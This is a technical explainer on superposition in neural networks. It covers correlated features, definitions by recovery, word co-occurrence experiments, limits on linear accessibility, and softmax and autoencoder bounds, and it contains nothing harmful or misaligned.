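where e_i is the reconstruction error. If the data vary only within the principal subspace, e_i is zero and the interference is exactly the part of the feature that the signal lacks. Real data also vary outside the subspace, so some interference remains harmful and can produce positive outputs for absent features. A ReLU with a negative bias can suppress these false positives, so a network with a ReLU at the output can filter some interference and make use of the rest.

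### Defining superposition by recovery

Prieto and colleagues define superposition by two conditions on a set of features. Each feature's direction must have a nonzero dot product with the direction of at least one other feature in the set. Some single decoder, linear or nonlinear, must also recover every feature in the set with an R² of at least 1 − ε, where ε is a tolerance the researcher chooses. A feature in such a set is in linear superposition if some linear decoder also reaches that R², and in nonlinear superposition if none does. The correlated pair is therefore in linear superposition at any tolerance of 0.1 or more.

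Shi and colleagues adopt this definition but point out that it allows sets of m or fewer features. The two overlapping directions for "cat" and "happy" meet both conditions, although the plane has room for two perpendicular ones. They therefore add a packing degree, which is the largest number of features that meet both conditions together, divided by m. A packing degree above 1 means the hidden layer holds more recoverable features than it has dimensions. The packing degree depends on the tolerance and the permitted decoders.

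They also define a superposition benefit, which compares an encoder with the best encoder of the same width whose feature directions are all perpendicular or zero. Each encoder is paired with its best decoder from the permitted class. With linear decoders, the correlated pair has a benefit of 0.36 − 0.2 = 0.16. The lower bound proved earlier implies that the benefit is never positive for uncorrelated features and linear decoders.

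### Twelve features on a circle

Prieto and colleagues first compared linear and ReLU networks on synthetic data with 12 binary features, one for each month. To generate an input, they pick one of 12 evenly spaced angles on a circle and add a little noise. Each feature has its own angle and is more likely to be active the closer that angle is to the chosen one. Neighboring features are therefore often active together, while opposite features rarely are.

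With the paper's default settings, about 4.3 of the 12 features are active on average, and the two largest eigenvalues of the correlation matrix are about 3.9 each. Two hidden dimensions can therefore reach a total R² of about 7.8, or an average of 0.65 per feature. If the features were uncorrelated, the total could not exceed 2.

The linear autoencoder learns the projector onto the principal subspace, which arranges the feature directions in a circle. The ReLU network finds the same arrangement when m is below 6. From m = 6 to m = 10, it instead gives anticorrelated features opposite directions and uses the ReLU to remove the negative interference. Six is also the smallest number of dimensions in which 12 features can form opposite pairs with every pair perpendicular to the others. At m = 12, each feature has its own dimension, and the directions no longer form a circle.

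The same change occurs with other patterns of correlation. When Prieto and colleagues generated data from a figure of eight and from a sphere, the linear and ReLU networks had similar overlaps in layers with two and three dimensions but different overlaps in wider layers.

Part of the explanation is that filtering interference requires longer feature directions than projection does. The squared lengths can add up to as much as n with filtering, compared with m for a projector. Weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at each training step, therefore favors the projector. Prieto and colleagues argue that this effect is strongest when m is much smaller than n.

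*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) seems to report the opposite, since less weight decay led to stronger superposition in its toy models. But the paper defines a well-represented feature as one whose vector has a length close to 1, and weight decay makes such vectors rarer. In a projector from 10,000 features to 200 dimensions, the average squared length is 0.02, so only a few features could meet this definition, even if strong correlations gave many of them a high R².

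### Words in Wikipedia text

Prieto and colleagues studied realistic correlations using WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Their features are the 10,000 most frequent words, excluding common function words. Each input covers 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs, and a feature is 1 if its word occurs anywhere in them and 0 otherwise. They trained tied networks with a ReLU at the output on about 1.6 million of these inputs.

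The months have cyclic correlations in this text. January, for example, occurs with February and December more often than with August. The first two principal components arrange the months in a circle, both for the month features and for their directions in a network with 1,000 hidden dimensions. The directions of seasonal words point toward those of the months they occur with, so "December" raises the output for "Christmas." When all twelve months are present, their contributions to "Christmas" nearly cancel, which prevents a false positive.

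A linear decoder trained to read the months reached an R² of 0.98, although no two months had perpendicular directions. The months are therefore in linear superposition by the definition above. However, 1,000 dimensions have room for 12 linearly independent directions, and a linear decoder can undo overlap among such directions even when the features are uncorrelated. So the months can be read without a ReLU, but the score doesn't show whether their directions span fewer than 12 dimensions.

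Prieto and colleagues also used a threshold of 0.5 to sort the words in a network with 800 hidden dimensions. The 522 most frequent words were in linear superposition, 4,073 others were in nonlinear superposition, and the remaining 5,405 were in neither group. Frequency also affects the arrangement. As the hidden layer widens, the months become nearly perpendicular, while Roman numerals, which are rarer, still form an ordered pattern.

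Words related to the Beatles benefit from both mechanisms. "Beatles" and the surnames of the band members have R² values above 0.5 on held-out text, but near zero when each word is the only active feature. In 81 percent of the held-out inputs that contain "Beatles," the surrounding words improve its reconstruction. When similar contexts occur without the word, the ReLU and a negative bias suppress the false positive. Context improves the reconstruction of "mbar," a unit of air pressure, in every held-out input that contains it.

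With 200 hidden dimensions, the directions of related words form clusters, such as names, sports and sciences. The clusters weaken at 800 dimensions but reappear when training includes weight decay. They also appear among words with an R² below 0.3, so clustering is not evidence that the network can recover individual words. It may have learned that a word is medical without storing which medical word it is.

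Longer stretches of text strengthen the shared structure, so fewer principal components account for 95 percent of the variance and a linear decoder can reproduce more of the ReLU network's output. Prieto and colleagues also found clusters and circles in a second text collection and in a two-layer transformer. They acknowledge that they have no complete mathematical account of when each mechanism dominates, and that their word data are much simpler than a language model's representations. They leave networks with separate encoder and decoder weights to future work.

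### Correlated pairs that collapse

Elhage and colleagues had already studied correlated features in their ReLU model and found a less favorable outcome for the individual features. They grouped features into sets whose members are active on the same inputs but have independent values. When there is room, the network gives the members of a set perpendicular directions, even if those directions overlap with features from other sets. With less room, it places the members side by side. If it has capacity for only one of two correlated features a and b, it stores their first principal component, (a + b)/√2, and drops their difference.

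The main experiment has three pairs of features and two hidden dimensions. When the activation probability is below about 0.05, all six features have distinct directions in a hexagon, with the members of each pair next to each other. One pair has collapsed onto a single direction at about 0.05 to 0.15, two pairs at about 0.15 to 0.2, and all three at about 0.25 to 0.5. Above 0.5, the solution approaches that of principal component analysis.

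A collapsed pair can still have high R² values. Under this distribution, the correlation between the two features is 3(1 − p)/(4 − 3p), which is about 0.75 when p is small and 0.6 at p = 0.5. If the network stores their sum exactly, each feature's R² is (1 + ρ)/2, where ρ is the correlation, so it lies between 0.8 and 0.875 for these values of p. No decoder can do better, because the two features are interchangeable and the best estimate of each is half the sum. The pair is in linear superposition at a tolerance of 0.2, but not in any kind of superposition at 0.1.

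The months do not collapse in this way because their correlations form a cycle, so the first two principal components give each month a distinct position on a circle. For separate pairs, the leading components are the sums of each pair's members, which cannot distinguish one member from the other. Similarly, Prieto and colleagues note in a footnote that all the principal components in the earlier experiment carry significant variance.

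Elhage and colleagues conclude that principal component analysis (PCA) and superposition are complementary strategies. Stronger correlation between features favors PCA, and greater sparsity favors superposition. In another experiment, with two sets of three correlated features and three hidden dimensions, the network first learned a linear PCA solution and then moved to a better nonlinear one.

### Superposition or fewer variables

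Prieto and colleagues instead describe principal component analysis as a form of superposition when features are correlated. Their argument depends on the features being distinct. A text can mention December without Christmas, so neither word is redundant. If a network can reconstruct more words than it has dimensions, and their directions overlap, anyone trying to identify these words in the hidden layer has to account for that overlap, whether or not the decoder is linear.

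The opposing view is that the hidden layer stores a few underlying variables and the features are different measurements of them. In the ball-on-a-spring example with one hidden dimension, the six camera coordinates are in linear superposition at every tolerance, with a packing degree of 6. But only one quantity in the scene changes, so it seems strange to say the network has packed six things into one dimension.

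Research on word statistics gives some support to the second view in the case of the months. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) treats the time of year as a hidden variable that affects many words, such as "ski" and "beach." To test this, the study removed all direct co-occurrences between months from a matrix of word associations. The months still formed a circle at some embedding dimensions when the matrix also included strongly seasonal words. Their order can therefore come from their associations with seasonal words.

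One underlying variable, such as the time of year, can still require several dimensions. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) analyzed the months in a different sample of Wikipedia, after filtering out most uses of "may" as a verb. The first two components, with eigenvalues of 2.17 and 1.59, form a circle. The next two, with eigenvalues of 0.88 and 0.76, form a circle that goes around twice per year. A linear network that keeps only the first circle therefore loses some of the association between months.

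*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) argues that some features are themselves multidimensional. Prieto and colleagues reply that a circle does not establish this, since compressing one-dimensional features can also produce one. But they also describe networks that arrange uncorrelated inputs in meaningful shapes. In one experiment, a network learned to predict the relative positions of pairs of US cities, and a linear readout recovered the coordinates of held-out cities with an R² of 0.98. Keeping only the coordinate directions lowered the network's accuracy from 98 to 93 percent, while removing them lowered it to 22 percent. This network clearly used the underlying variables. For the months, the match with co-occurrence instead suggests compression of correlated words.

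Definitions of superposition give different answers because they measure different things. Elhage and colleagues write that superposition means having more features than dimensions. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) counts only features whose directions are not close to zero. The table applies this count and the other criteria to two features, each with variance 1, in one dimension.

| Criterion | Correlation 0.8, W = [1, 1]/√2 | Correlation 0, W = [1, −1]/√2 |
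|---|---|---|
| More nonzero directions than dimensions | Yes | Yes |
| Linear superposition at tolerance 0.5 | Yes | Yes |
| Linear superposition at tolerance 0.1 | Yes | No |
| Linear superposition at tolerance 0.05 | No | No |
| Lower error than any perpendicular code, using linear decoders | Yes, by 0.16 | No |

The tolerance matters even without correlation. If k uncorrelated features each have a linear R² of at least 1 − ε, the total limit gives k ≤ m/(1 − ε). At a tolerance of ε = 0.5, up to 2m features can meet this threshold, and opposite pairs reach that limit. Linear superposition of more than m features requires correlation only when the tolerance is below 1/(m + 1).

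The 522 words are fewer than the network's 800 dimensions, and at the same threshold a linear decoder could recover up to 1,600 uncorrelated features, so the count alone does not show that correlation helped. A stricter threshold would also change some words' labels. For example, a word with an R² of 0.6 from a linear decoder and 0.95 from the ReLU network is in linear superposition at a threshold of 0.5 and in nonlinear superposition at 0.9.

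A test that changes one feature at a time does not require choosing a tolerance. If feature i increases by 1 and the others stay the same, the output of a linear network changes by column i of M. Ideally, only output i would change, and by exactly 1. The squared error in these responses, summed over all features, is the squared Frobenius norm of I − M, which is at least n − m for any matrix of rank m. This bound does not depend on the correlations, so a linear network can respond correctly to at most m features individually.

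In the pair with correlation 0.8, raising feature 1 alone raises both outputs by ½. The ReLU network with W = [1, −1] passes the test on either feature when the other is absent. The word "Beatles" fails the test even in a ReLU network, because it has almost no effect on its own output until related words are present.

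## When small errors on inactive features do not count

Squared error adds up the errors on all outputs, including those for absent features. When features are sparse, absent features vastly outnumber active ones, so small errors on their outputs can dominate the loss. Many uses of a hidden layer can tolerate these errors. A researcher who trains a linear probe (a linear readout for one named feature) often only wants to know whether the feature is active, and a readout of 0.1 for an absent feature does not change the answer.

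### 100,000 features in 1,000 dimensions

Suppose 100,000 features have random directions of length 1 in a hidden layer with 1,000 dimensions. Each input has 10 active features, all with the value 1. The dot product of two random directions is zero on average, with a standard deviation of 1/√1000, or about 0.03. The tied readout of an inactive feature is the sum of ten such dot products, so its standard deviation is √(10/1000) = 0.1. The readout of an active feature is 1 plus the sum of nine such dot products.

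Suppose a feature counts as active if its readout exceeds 0.5. For an absent feature, this threshold is five standard deviations above the mean, and a normally distributed quantity exceeds its mean by that much about three times in ten million. With 99,990 absent features, there are on average about 0.03 false positives per input, and missed active features are much rarer. The thresholded readouts therefore identify exactly the active features on about 97 percent of inputs. Raising the threshold to 0.6 reduces failures to about one input in 4,500.

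Yet the squared error of these readouts adds up to about 1,000 per input, because each absent feature contributes about 0.01. A network that outputs zeros for everything has an error of 10.

Multiplying all the readouts by 0.01 lowers their error to 9.9. The active features now have readouts near 0.01, and a threshold of 0.005 separates them from the rest as well as before. No linear network can get the error noticeably below 9.9, because 1,000 dimensions can retain only about 1 percent of the variance of 100,000 equal features. But a network that stores 1,000 features exactly and ignores the other 99,000 also has an error of 9.9, and it misses 99 percent of the active features.

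| Output | Total squared error | Inputs on which a threshold finds exactly the active features |
|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 10 | None |
| Tied readouts, random directions | About 1,000 | About 97% |
| The same readouts multiplied by 0.01 | 9.9 | About 97% |
| 1,000 features stored exactly, the rest ignored | 9.9 | Almost none |
| Tied readouts, rounded to 0 or 1 at the threshold | 0.03 | About 97% |

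So linear probes can read far more features than there are dimensions, even though a linear autoencoder gains nothing from superposing them. The squared error is the same in the third and fourth rows, and if the features differed in importance, storing only the most important ones would give a lower error. The total R² is still at most m, since each feature's linear R² is only about 0.01. The threshold is nonlinear, and using its result as the output lowers the error from about 1,000 to 0.03.

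The example depends on active features having large values. If their values were uniform between 0 and 1, as in the toy model, about half would fall below a threshold of 0.5.

### Linear accessibility

Garg and colleagues separate two claims that Elhage and colleagues had treated as going together. Features are linearly represented if the hidden layer is a sum of feature directions, h = Wx. They are linearly accessible if there is also a fixed vector r_i for reading each feature such that

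|r_i · h − x_i| < ε for every feature i

on every allowed input. The allowed inputs are those with at most k active features, whose values lie between −1 and 1. The tolerance ε applies to each feature separately, so 100,000 errors just below ε still count as success.

A layer of width on the order of k² log n / ε² is enough to make n features linearly accessible with error at most ε when at most k are active. For fixed k and ε, the number of features can therefore grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. The proof assigns each feature a random direction and reads the feature along that direction. If no two directions have a dot product larger than ε/k in absolute value, k active features add at most ε of interference to any readout. In a layer of width m, the dot product of two random directions exceeds μ in absolute value with probability at most 2 exp(−mμ²/2), so a wide enough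 layer can keep every pair below ε/k. With 100,000 features, k = 10 and ε = 0.5, this argument requires about 18,400 dimensions.

A nonlinear decoder needs a width of only about k log(n/k). This is a classical result from compressed sensing, the study of how to recover sparse signals from a small number of measurements. The decoder outputs the set of feature values with the smallest sum of absolute values among all sets that would produce the observed h.

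In the triangle example, the three directions are 120 degrees apart. If only feature 1 is active, with value 1, the hidden vector is w_1. Because the three directions add up to zero, the feature values (1 + t, t, t) produce the same hidden vector for any t. The sum of their absolute values, |1 + t| + 2|t|, is smallest at t = 0, so the decoder returns exactly (1, 0, 0), without the interference in the tied readout. The method fails in such a narrow layer when two features are active. The values (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, −1) produce the same hidden vector, and the decoder returns the second because its absolute values add up to 1 rather than 2.

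### Why linear access needs nearly k² dimensions

Garg and colleagues also prove that linear access requires a width of at least the order of

(k² / log k) log(n/k),

which nearly matches the width that suffices. The proof has to cover readout vectors that differ from the feature directions, so it is not enough to show that some of the feature directions overlap. It uses the n × n matrix whose entries are r_i · w_j. This matrix has rank at most m, and its diagonal entries must be within ε of 1.

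A 2003 theorem by Noga Alon limits how close a low-rank matrix can come to the identity. If a matrix with N rows has ones on the diagonal and every other entry is smaller than δ, its rank must be at least on the order of log N / (δ² log(1/δ)). Taking δ = ε/k produces the k² in the bound. In a layer narrower than this bound, every group of about n/(4k) features contains a pair in which one feature adds more than ε/k to the other's readout.

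The proof needs many features that interfere with the same readout, because the interference from a single pair like this may be far below ε. Turán's theorem limits how many connections a network of points can have without containing a fully connected group of a given size. Here it implies that there are so many interfering pairs that some feature has at least 2k others interfering with its readout. At least k of these push the readout in the same direction. When exactly k such features are active at full strength, their combined interference exceeds ε, even though the feature being read out is absent.

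Adding a bias and an activation function to each readout barely helps. Garg and colleagues show that for features that are either 0 or 1, the required width has the same lower bound as before, even though each readout only has to be positive exactly when its feature is active. An increasing function such as a ReLU cannot reverse the order of two readouts. If a feature's readout is higher on an input where the feature is absent than on one where it is active, no bias or increasing activation can separate the two cases.

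The worst-case bound is consistent with the earlier example of two features in one dimension, where a ReLU raised each feature's R² from 0.5 to 0.974. R² depends on the average error, which rare inputs barely affect. The bound concerns whether a readout can tell an active feature from an absent one on every allowed input, including very rare ones.

### Typical inputs need fewer dimensions

The 1,000-dimensional layer in the earlier example is too narrow for the worst case. For a given feature, the ten others that overlap with it most have dot products with it averaging about 0.125. If exactly those ten are active, the inactive feature has a readout of about 1.25, higher than a typical active feature's. Such an input exists for nearly every feature, but random inputs are almost never of this kind.

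Enrico Vompa analyzes this typical case in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*. He fixes a set of k active features and then draws all the feature directions at random. Without noise in the hidden layer, every tied readout is within ε of its true value with probability at least 1 − δ if

m ≥ (2k/ε²) ln(2n/δ).

With 100,000 features, k = 10, ε = 0.5 and a failure probability of 1 percent, this requires about 1,350 dimensions instead of 18,400. The formula somewhat overestimates the number of dimensions needed. Vompa also ran 40,000 simulated trials for each of many combinations of width, sparsity and number of features. As failures became rare, their frequency approached an estimate based on the normal distribution, like the one in the example above.

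The difference between k and k² comes from how interference adds up. Random overlaps have random signs and partly cancel, so k of them together are about √k times as large as one. In the worst case, they all have the same sign and together are k times as large as one. To keep the total within a fixed tolerance, each overlap must shrink in proportion to 1/√k in the typical case and 1/k in the worst case. Since the overlaps of random directions are proportional to 1/√m, the width m has to grow in proportion to k in the typical case and k² in the worst case.

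| Decoder | Inputs covered | Width that suffices, up to constants | Effect of doubling k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonlinear | Every set of k active features | k log(n/k) | About twice as wide |
| Linear | A fixed set, with high probability | k log n | Twice as wide |
| Linear | Every set of k active features | k² log n | Four times as wide |

The two linear results are compatible because Garg and colleagues require one choice of directions to work for every active set, while Vompa's result is that most choices work for any one active set. A typical choice therefore works for most active sets. But there are about 3 × 10⁴³ ways to choose ten features out of 100,000, so even with a tiny failure rate, the readouts fail on an enormous number of combinations. Shi and colleagues likewise caution that the worst-case width does not determine average accuracy under a particular distribution of features.

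It is unclear which result is more relevant to a trained network. Vompa's proof assumes that the active features are chosen independently of the directions, and he calls the connection to language models speculative. In Prieto and colleagues' word networks, related words had related directions, so their interference was more likely to have the same sign and canceled less than the random model predicts. This can help with familiar combinations of words, but it makes unusual ones harder to decode.

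*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) also studies unusual combinations, testing decoders on synthetic data that differ from the training data. Linear probes did badly as superposition increased, even though they were trained with the true feature values. With 10,000 features, their score, which is based on the correlation between recovered and true features, fell below 0.1. An iterative nonlinear decoder given the true feature directions scored at least 0.83 at every size. But a feature can still be detectable when the correlation is low. In the example with 100,000 features, the correlation between a feature and its readout is also only about 0.1, yet a threshold works on nearly all inputs.

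Nobody knows the true directions in a language model, so researchers estimate them with sparse autoencoders, which learn to describe each hidden vector as a sum of a few directions. A standard sparse autoencoder encodes its input with one linear map followed by a simple nonlinearity. Vompa suggests that the limits of linear access could explain why these networks handle new combinations poorly. The experiments in *Stop Probing, Start Coding* point to errors in the learned directions as another cause. Replacing the encoder with the iterative decoder while keeping the same directions did not help, because many of them were substantially wrong.

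### Training on one feature at a time

A threshold only changes how we read an existing layer, but a different training loss can lead even a fully linear network to learn overlapping directions. Two researchers tested this in 2025. They spent about 30 hours on the experiment and presented the results with little confidence. They removed the ReLU from the toy model and gave it 100 features and two hidden dimensions. Each input had one target feature with a value between 0 and 1. Every other feature was active with probability 0.95, but with a value of at most 0.1. The loss was the squared error on the target feature's output alone.

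The earlier formula for the linear loss explains why this change matters. With the best bias, the average loss is now

(1/n) Σ_i [v_target (1 − |w_i|²)² + v_other Σ_{j≠i} (w_i · w_j)²],

where v_target is the variance of a target's value and v_other is the variance of each background feature. These are the same two terms as in the ordinary linear loss, where they always have equal weight. Here v_target is 1/12 and v_other is about 0.0009, so the first term has about 92 times the weight of the second.

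Storing two features in perpendicular directions and ignoring the other 98 gives an average loss of about 0.082. Spreading the directions of all 100 features evenly around a circle, each with a squared length of 0.65, lowers the loss to 0.029. The network is linear and the features are uncorrelated, so the improvement comes entirely from the loss function.

The researchers tested the trained network by activating one feature at a time and checking whether that feature's output was the largest. This was true for 31 of the 100 features. When trained without any background features, the network could fairly easily identify more than 50.

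Commenters objected that ignoring the inactive features makes the task much too easy. A network must store its features in a way that lets later computation read them with little interference. One commenter had tried similar losses in other work and always found that they made the task unrealistically easy. The researchers agreed that their setting differs from the original linear model and that the experiment works because the target is selected. But they did not regard this as cheating, since real networks might have an effective way to handle heavy interference. They also suggested that selecting one output acts as a hidden nonlinearity.

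The formula supports the objection. Placing 50 features on one axis and 50 on a perpendicular axis gives the same loss as the circle, although the 50 features on each axis would be indistinguishable. Without background features, all 100 directions could be identical. Every output would equal the value of the one active feature, so the target's output would always be correct, and the network would have zero loss without representing which feature is active.

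The loss also doesn't show how large the interference is. If 100 directions of length 1 are evenly spaced around a circle and one feature has the value 1, the squared errors on the other 99 outputs add up to 49. Outputting all zeros would give a total squared error of 1.

### Selecting the largest output

The test used in that experiment, which picks the feature with the largest output, does require the directions to be different. It can work for any number of features in two dimensions. Suppose n directions of length 1 are evenly spaced around a circle and only feature i is active, with value 1. Its own readout is 1, and the readout of a feature at angle θ from it is cos θ. The closest competitors are its two neighbors, so feature i wins by a margin of

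1 − cos(2π/n).

The margin is positive for every n, but it shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n². It is about 0.002 for 100 features and about 0.00002 for 1,000. In the earlier layer with 1,000 dimensions and 100,000 features, a typical feature's closest competitor has a readout of about 0.14, so the margin is about 0.86.

With a margin of 0.002, a neighbor whose direction is just 0.2 percent longer than a feature's can have the largest output even when the neighbor is absent. The researchers found that these slightly longer neighbors caused their network's mistakes.

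The method also relies on only one feature being active. Suppose two of the 100 features on the circle are active with value 1, and their directions are 72 degrees apart. Each has a readout of about 1.31. The feature halfway between them is inactive, but its readout is about 1.62, so the method selects the wrong feature.

### Softmax output layers

Language models select among outputs in a similar way. Their last layer assigns a score to every token (a word or piece of a word) by taking the dot product of the hidden vector with that token's own vector, sometimes with a bias. The softmax function turns the scores s_i into probabilities:

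probability of token i = exp(s_i) / Σ_j exp(s_j).

Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct token. It does not require the scores of other tokens to be zero. Adding the same number to every score does not change the loss, and a wrong token's score has little effect if it is far enough below the correct token's. But unlike the loss in the experiment, cross-entropy depends on how large the outputs are relative to one another. If all the token vectors were identical, each of the n tokens would have probability 1/n, and the loss would be log n.

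This comparison favors token vectors that are easy to separate. *Generalized Neural Collapse for a Large Number of Classes* (Jiang, Qu and colleagues, 2023) studies classifiers with more classes than hidden dimensions. Its classifiers use class and hidden vectors of length 1 and multiply the scores by a large constant before the softmax. As that constant grows, the best class vectors maximize the smallest distance between any one of them and the convex hull of the others (the region the others enclose). For n evenly spaced directions on a circle, this distance is 1 − cos(2π/n), the same as the margin above.

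Jiang and colleagues tested the theory on an image classifier with 100 classes and only ten dimensions in its last hidden layer. When the constant was large enough, the trained class vectors came close to the predicted arrangement. Similar classes, such as cats and dogs, tended to receive neighboring vectors, and the classifier did worse when the researchers forced a different assignment of vectors to classes.

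Without biases, a class whose vector lies inside the convex hull of the others can never have the largest score. Its vector is a weighted average of other class vectors, so its score is the same weighted average of their scores and cannot exceed all of them. On the circle with 100 directions, shortening one of them by slightly more than 0.2 percent puts it inside the hull. In *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022) used a test that also covers biases to check 7 language models and 143 translation models. They found tokens that could never come first in 13 of the translation models. These were mostly rare or garbled tokens, so the effect on translation quality was probably small.

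A narrow layer restricts the full set of probabilities much more than it restricts the top choice. *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (2017) considers a table of log-probabilities with one row for each context and one column for each token. The scores are products of hidden vectors and token vectors, so without biases their table has rank at most m. Softmax turns the scores into log-probabilities by subtracting one number from each row, which raises the rank by at most one. If a language's true log-probabilities have rank above m + 1, no model with that output layer can match them in every context, however powerful its earlier layers are. The linear autoencoder has the same kind of rank limit.

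The limit also restricts how tokens can be ranked. Grivas and colleagues show that with four classes, two dimensions and no biases, only 12 of the 24 possible rankings can occur. With 100 directions evenly spaced around a circle, any token can come first, but the top two are always neighbors, so only 100 of the 4,950 possible pairs can take the first two places.

Two more dimensions remove this restriction on pairs. Give the token at angle θ the coordinates cos θ, sin θ, cos 2θ and sin 2θ, and consider the expression

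−(1 − cos(θ − a))(1 − cos(θ − b)).

The product is zero at the angles a and b and negative everywhere else. Multiplying it out gives a constant plus a weighted sum of the four coordinates. A hidden vector made of those weights therefore gives the tokens at a and b equal scores and every other token a lower score. The same construction gives any k tokens the highest scores using 2k dimensions.

This hidden vector is generally not the sum of the two tokens' vectors. The earlier layers of a language model can compute it because they are nonlinear, whereas the encoder in the linear model of superposition can only add up one fixed direction for each active feature.

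*Lost in Backpropagation* (Godey and Artzi, 2026) uses the circle to prove that two dimensions are enough to give the most likely token its correct probability, to any precision. The proof places the token vectors on a circle and points the hidden vector at the correct token. When the hidden vector has length zero, all the tokens are equally likely. As it grows longer, the correct token's probability approaches 1, so each probability in between corresponds to some length. But with 100 tokens, a probability of 99 percent requires a hidden vector about 2,700 times as long as the token vectors.

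Training may still fail to find such a solution. To test this, Godey and Artzi created an artificial language in which every text repeats a single symbol. A transformer with 576 hidden dimensions learned the language when there were few symbols, but learned it less well as the vocabulary grew. With 131,072 symbols, it did not converge properly at any learning rate they tried, and the text it generated did not keep repeating the starting symbol.

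They attribute this to the output layer, which compresses the training signal. The loss gives a desired change for every score, but only the part that passes through the output matrix reaches the earlier layers. In several families of language models, this step removed 95 to 99 percent of the gradient's length. The missing part consists of score changes that no change in the hidden vector could have produced, so its size alone does not prove that training suffers. The artificial language provides more direct evidence, but its training set stayed at 41 million tokens while the vocabulary grew, so the average number of occurrences per symbol fell from about 40,000 to about 300. This scarcity may account for part of the failure.

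## Where in a network superposition can pay

In a language model, the softmax comes between the last hidden layer and the loss, as the ReLU does in the toy model. Most networks also have nonlinear steps before the hidden layer, but those cannot make superposition reduce the loss in the same way. If everything after the hidden layer is linear and the loss is squared error on every output, no encoder achieves a lower loss than principal component analysis.

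### Four combinations of encoder and decoder

Suppose two independent features are each 1 with probability 0.05 and 0 otherwise, and the network has a single hidden number h.

| Encoder | Decoder | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Linear | At least 0.0475 |
| Any function of the input | Linear | At least 0.0475 |
| Linear, h = x_1 − x_2 | One ReLU on each output | 0.005 |
| Linear, h = x_1 + 2x_2 | Two layers with ReLUs between them | 0 |
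| Nonlinear | Nonlinear | 0 is possible |

The code h = x_1 + 2x_2 takes the values 0, 1, 2 and 3 on the four possible inputs, so h identifies the input. The expression ReLU(h − 1) − ReLU(h − 2) is 0 when h is 0 or 1, and 1 when h is 2 or 3. It therefore equals x_2, and subtracting 2x_2 from h leaves x_1. A linear decoder cannot recover both features from h. Its lowest possible error is 0.0475, the same as if the network had dropped a feature.

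With binary features, a linear encoder can already give every input a different h, so a nonlinear encoder has no advantage. The toy model's values vary continuously between 0 and 1, so any linear encoder with one hidden number gives the same h to all the inputs along a line segment. The opposite pair with a ReLU then has the total error of p²/3 calculated earlier, because both outputs are too low by the smaller value. A nonlinear encoder can instead set h = x_1 when x_1 is larger and h = −x_2 otherwise. With the same ReLU decoder, it reproduces the larger feature exactly and outputs 0 for the smaller one, which halves the error to p²/6. At p = 0.05, the error is 0.0004 instead of 0.0008.

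### The outputs of a linear decoder lie in one flat

Let g be any function that turns the input into m hidden numbers. It can have many layers, jump from one value to another, or look up the answer in a table. A linear decoder then outputs

Dg(x) + b,

which is the constant b plus a weighted sum of the m columns of D. Every output therefore lies in one flat, meaning a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional counterpart that need not pass through the origin. The flat has at most m dimensions. The encoder chooses where in the flat each input lands, but no choice of hidden numbers produces an output outside it.

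The squared error on an input is therefore at least its squared distance from the flat. Let P be the orthogonal projector onto the space that the columns of D span, and let μ again be the vector of feature means. The average squared distance is

E |(I − P)(x − b)|² = tr[(I − P)Σ] + |(I − P)(μ − b)|².

The last term is never negative. The trace is the variance that P discards, which the budget argument for linear autoencoders already bounds from below. With λ_1 ≥ … ≥ λ_n as the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix Σ, this gives

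error ≥ λ_(m+1) + … + λ_n

for every encoder. Principal component analysis attains this bound with a linear encoder.

Bourlard and Kamp proved the result in 1988 for autoencoders with one hidden layer. *Autoencoders reloaded* (Bourlard and Kabil, 2022) restates it for hidden units with sigmoid or any other nonlinear activation functions. The argument above doesn't depend on how the encoder works, so it also covers deep encoders.

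The proof also gives the best encoder for a given decoder. The reconstruction of each input should be the nearest point on the flat, which is a linear function of the input plus a constant. If the columns of D are linearly independent, only one set of hidden values produces that point, so a nonlinear encoder that reaches the minimum must agree with a linear one on essentially all the data.

Weighting features by importance does not get around the bound, because rescaling the outputs maps one flat to another. For uncorrelated features, the bound is again the sum of the n − m smallest values of I_i v_i. Overlap can still help with correlated features, as it does in a linear autoencoder, but it cannot do better than the principal components.

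The argument requires more outputs than hidden units, so it does not rule out superposition in the model of Scherlis and colleagues, where squaring units feed a linear output and superposition lowers the error. That network has a single output, and even one hidden unit gives a flat with as many dimensions as the output space. The features overlap in the weighted sums that enter the hidden units, before the squaring.

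### An encoder that stores one bit per unit

*Compression of Structured Data with Autoencoders* (Kögler, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2024) studies an encoder that cannot imitate a linear one. Each hidden unit computes a weighted sum of the features and keeps only its sign, +1 or −1. A network with a smooth activation function can shrink its encoder weights until the function is almost linear over the range it receives, but shrinking the weights does not change the sign of a sum.

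Their main theorem concerns sparse Gaussian features, which are nonzero with probability p and then have variance 1/p, so that the overall variance is 1 at every p. Let r = m/n be the number of hidden bits per feature. With a linear decoder, training reaches an average squared error per feature of

1 − 2r/π.

At r = ½ the error is about 0.68, whether the features are dense or almost always absent. Principal component analysis, which stores real numbers instead of bits, has an error of 1 − r = 0.5 on the same data. The encoder weights also follow nearly the same path throughout training in the sparse and dense cases.

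The theorem holds in the limit of large networks, with r below 1 and p fixed, and for one training procedure. Training starts from random weights. Each small step computes the best decoder exactly, moves the encoder along the gradient with a little added noise, and rescales each encoder row to length 1. The theorem doesn't rule out a better sign-based encoder that this procedure fails to find. The flat argument covers every encoder, but its limit is 0.5, so the range between 0.5 and 0.68 remains open.

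Within that range, overlap can help. If each bit encodes a single feature, the error is 1 − 2rp/π, or about 0.97 at r = ½ and p = 0.1. The error is this high because a bit has only two values and cannot mark a sparse feature as absent. The trained encoder instead mixes many features into each weighted sum, so the sums are roughly Gaussian at every p and sparsity makes no difference. Mixing reduces the error that the sign function adds, but the total stays above that of principal component analysis.

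If the features are instead 0 or ±1/√p, the one-bit-per-feature code has an error of 1 − rp. This is lower than the mixed code's error when the features are dense enough that p exceeds 2/π, or about 0.64. In experiments with 200 features and 200 hidden units, training switched from a random rotation to one bit per feature at about this value. At p = 0.8, the error plateaued at the mixed code's level before dropping to the lower value.

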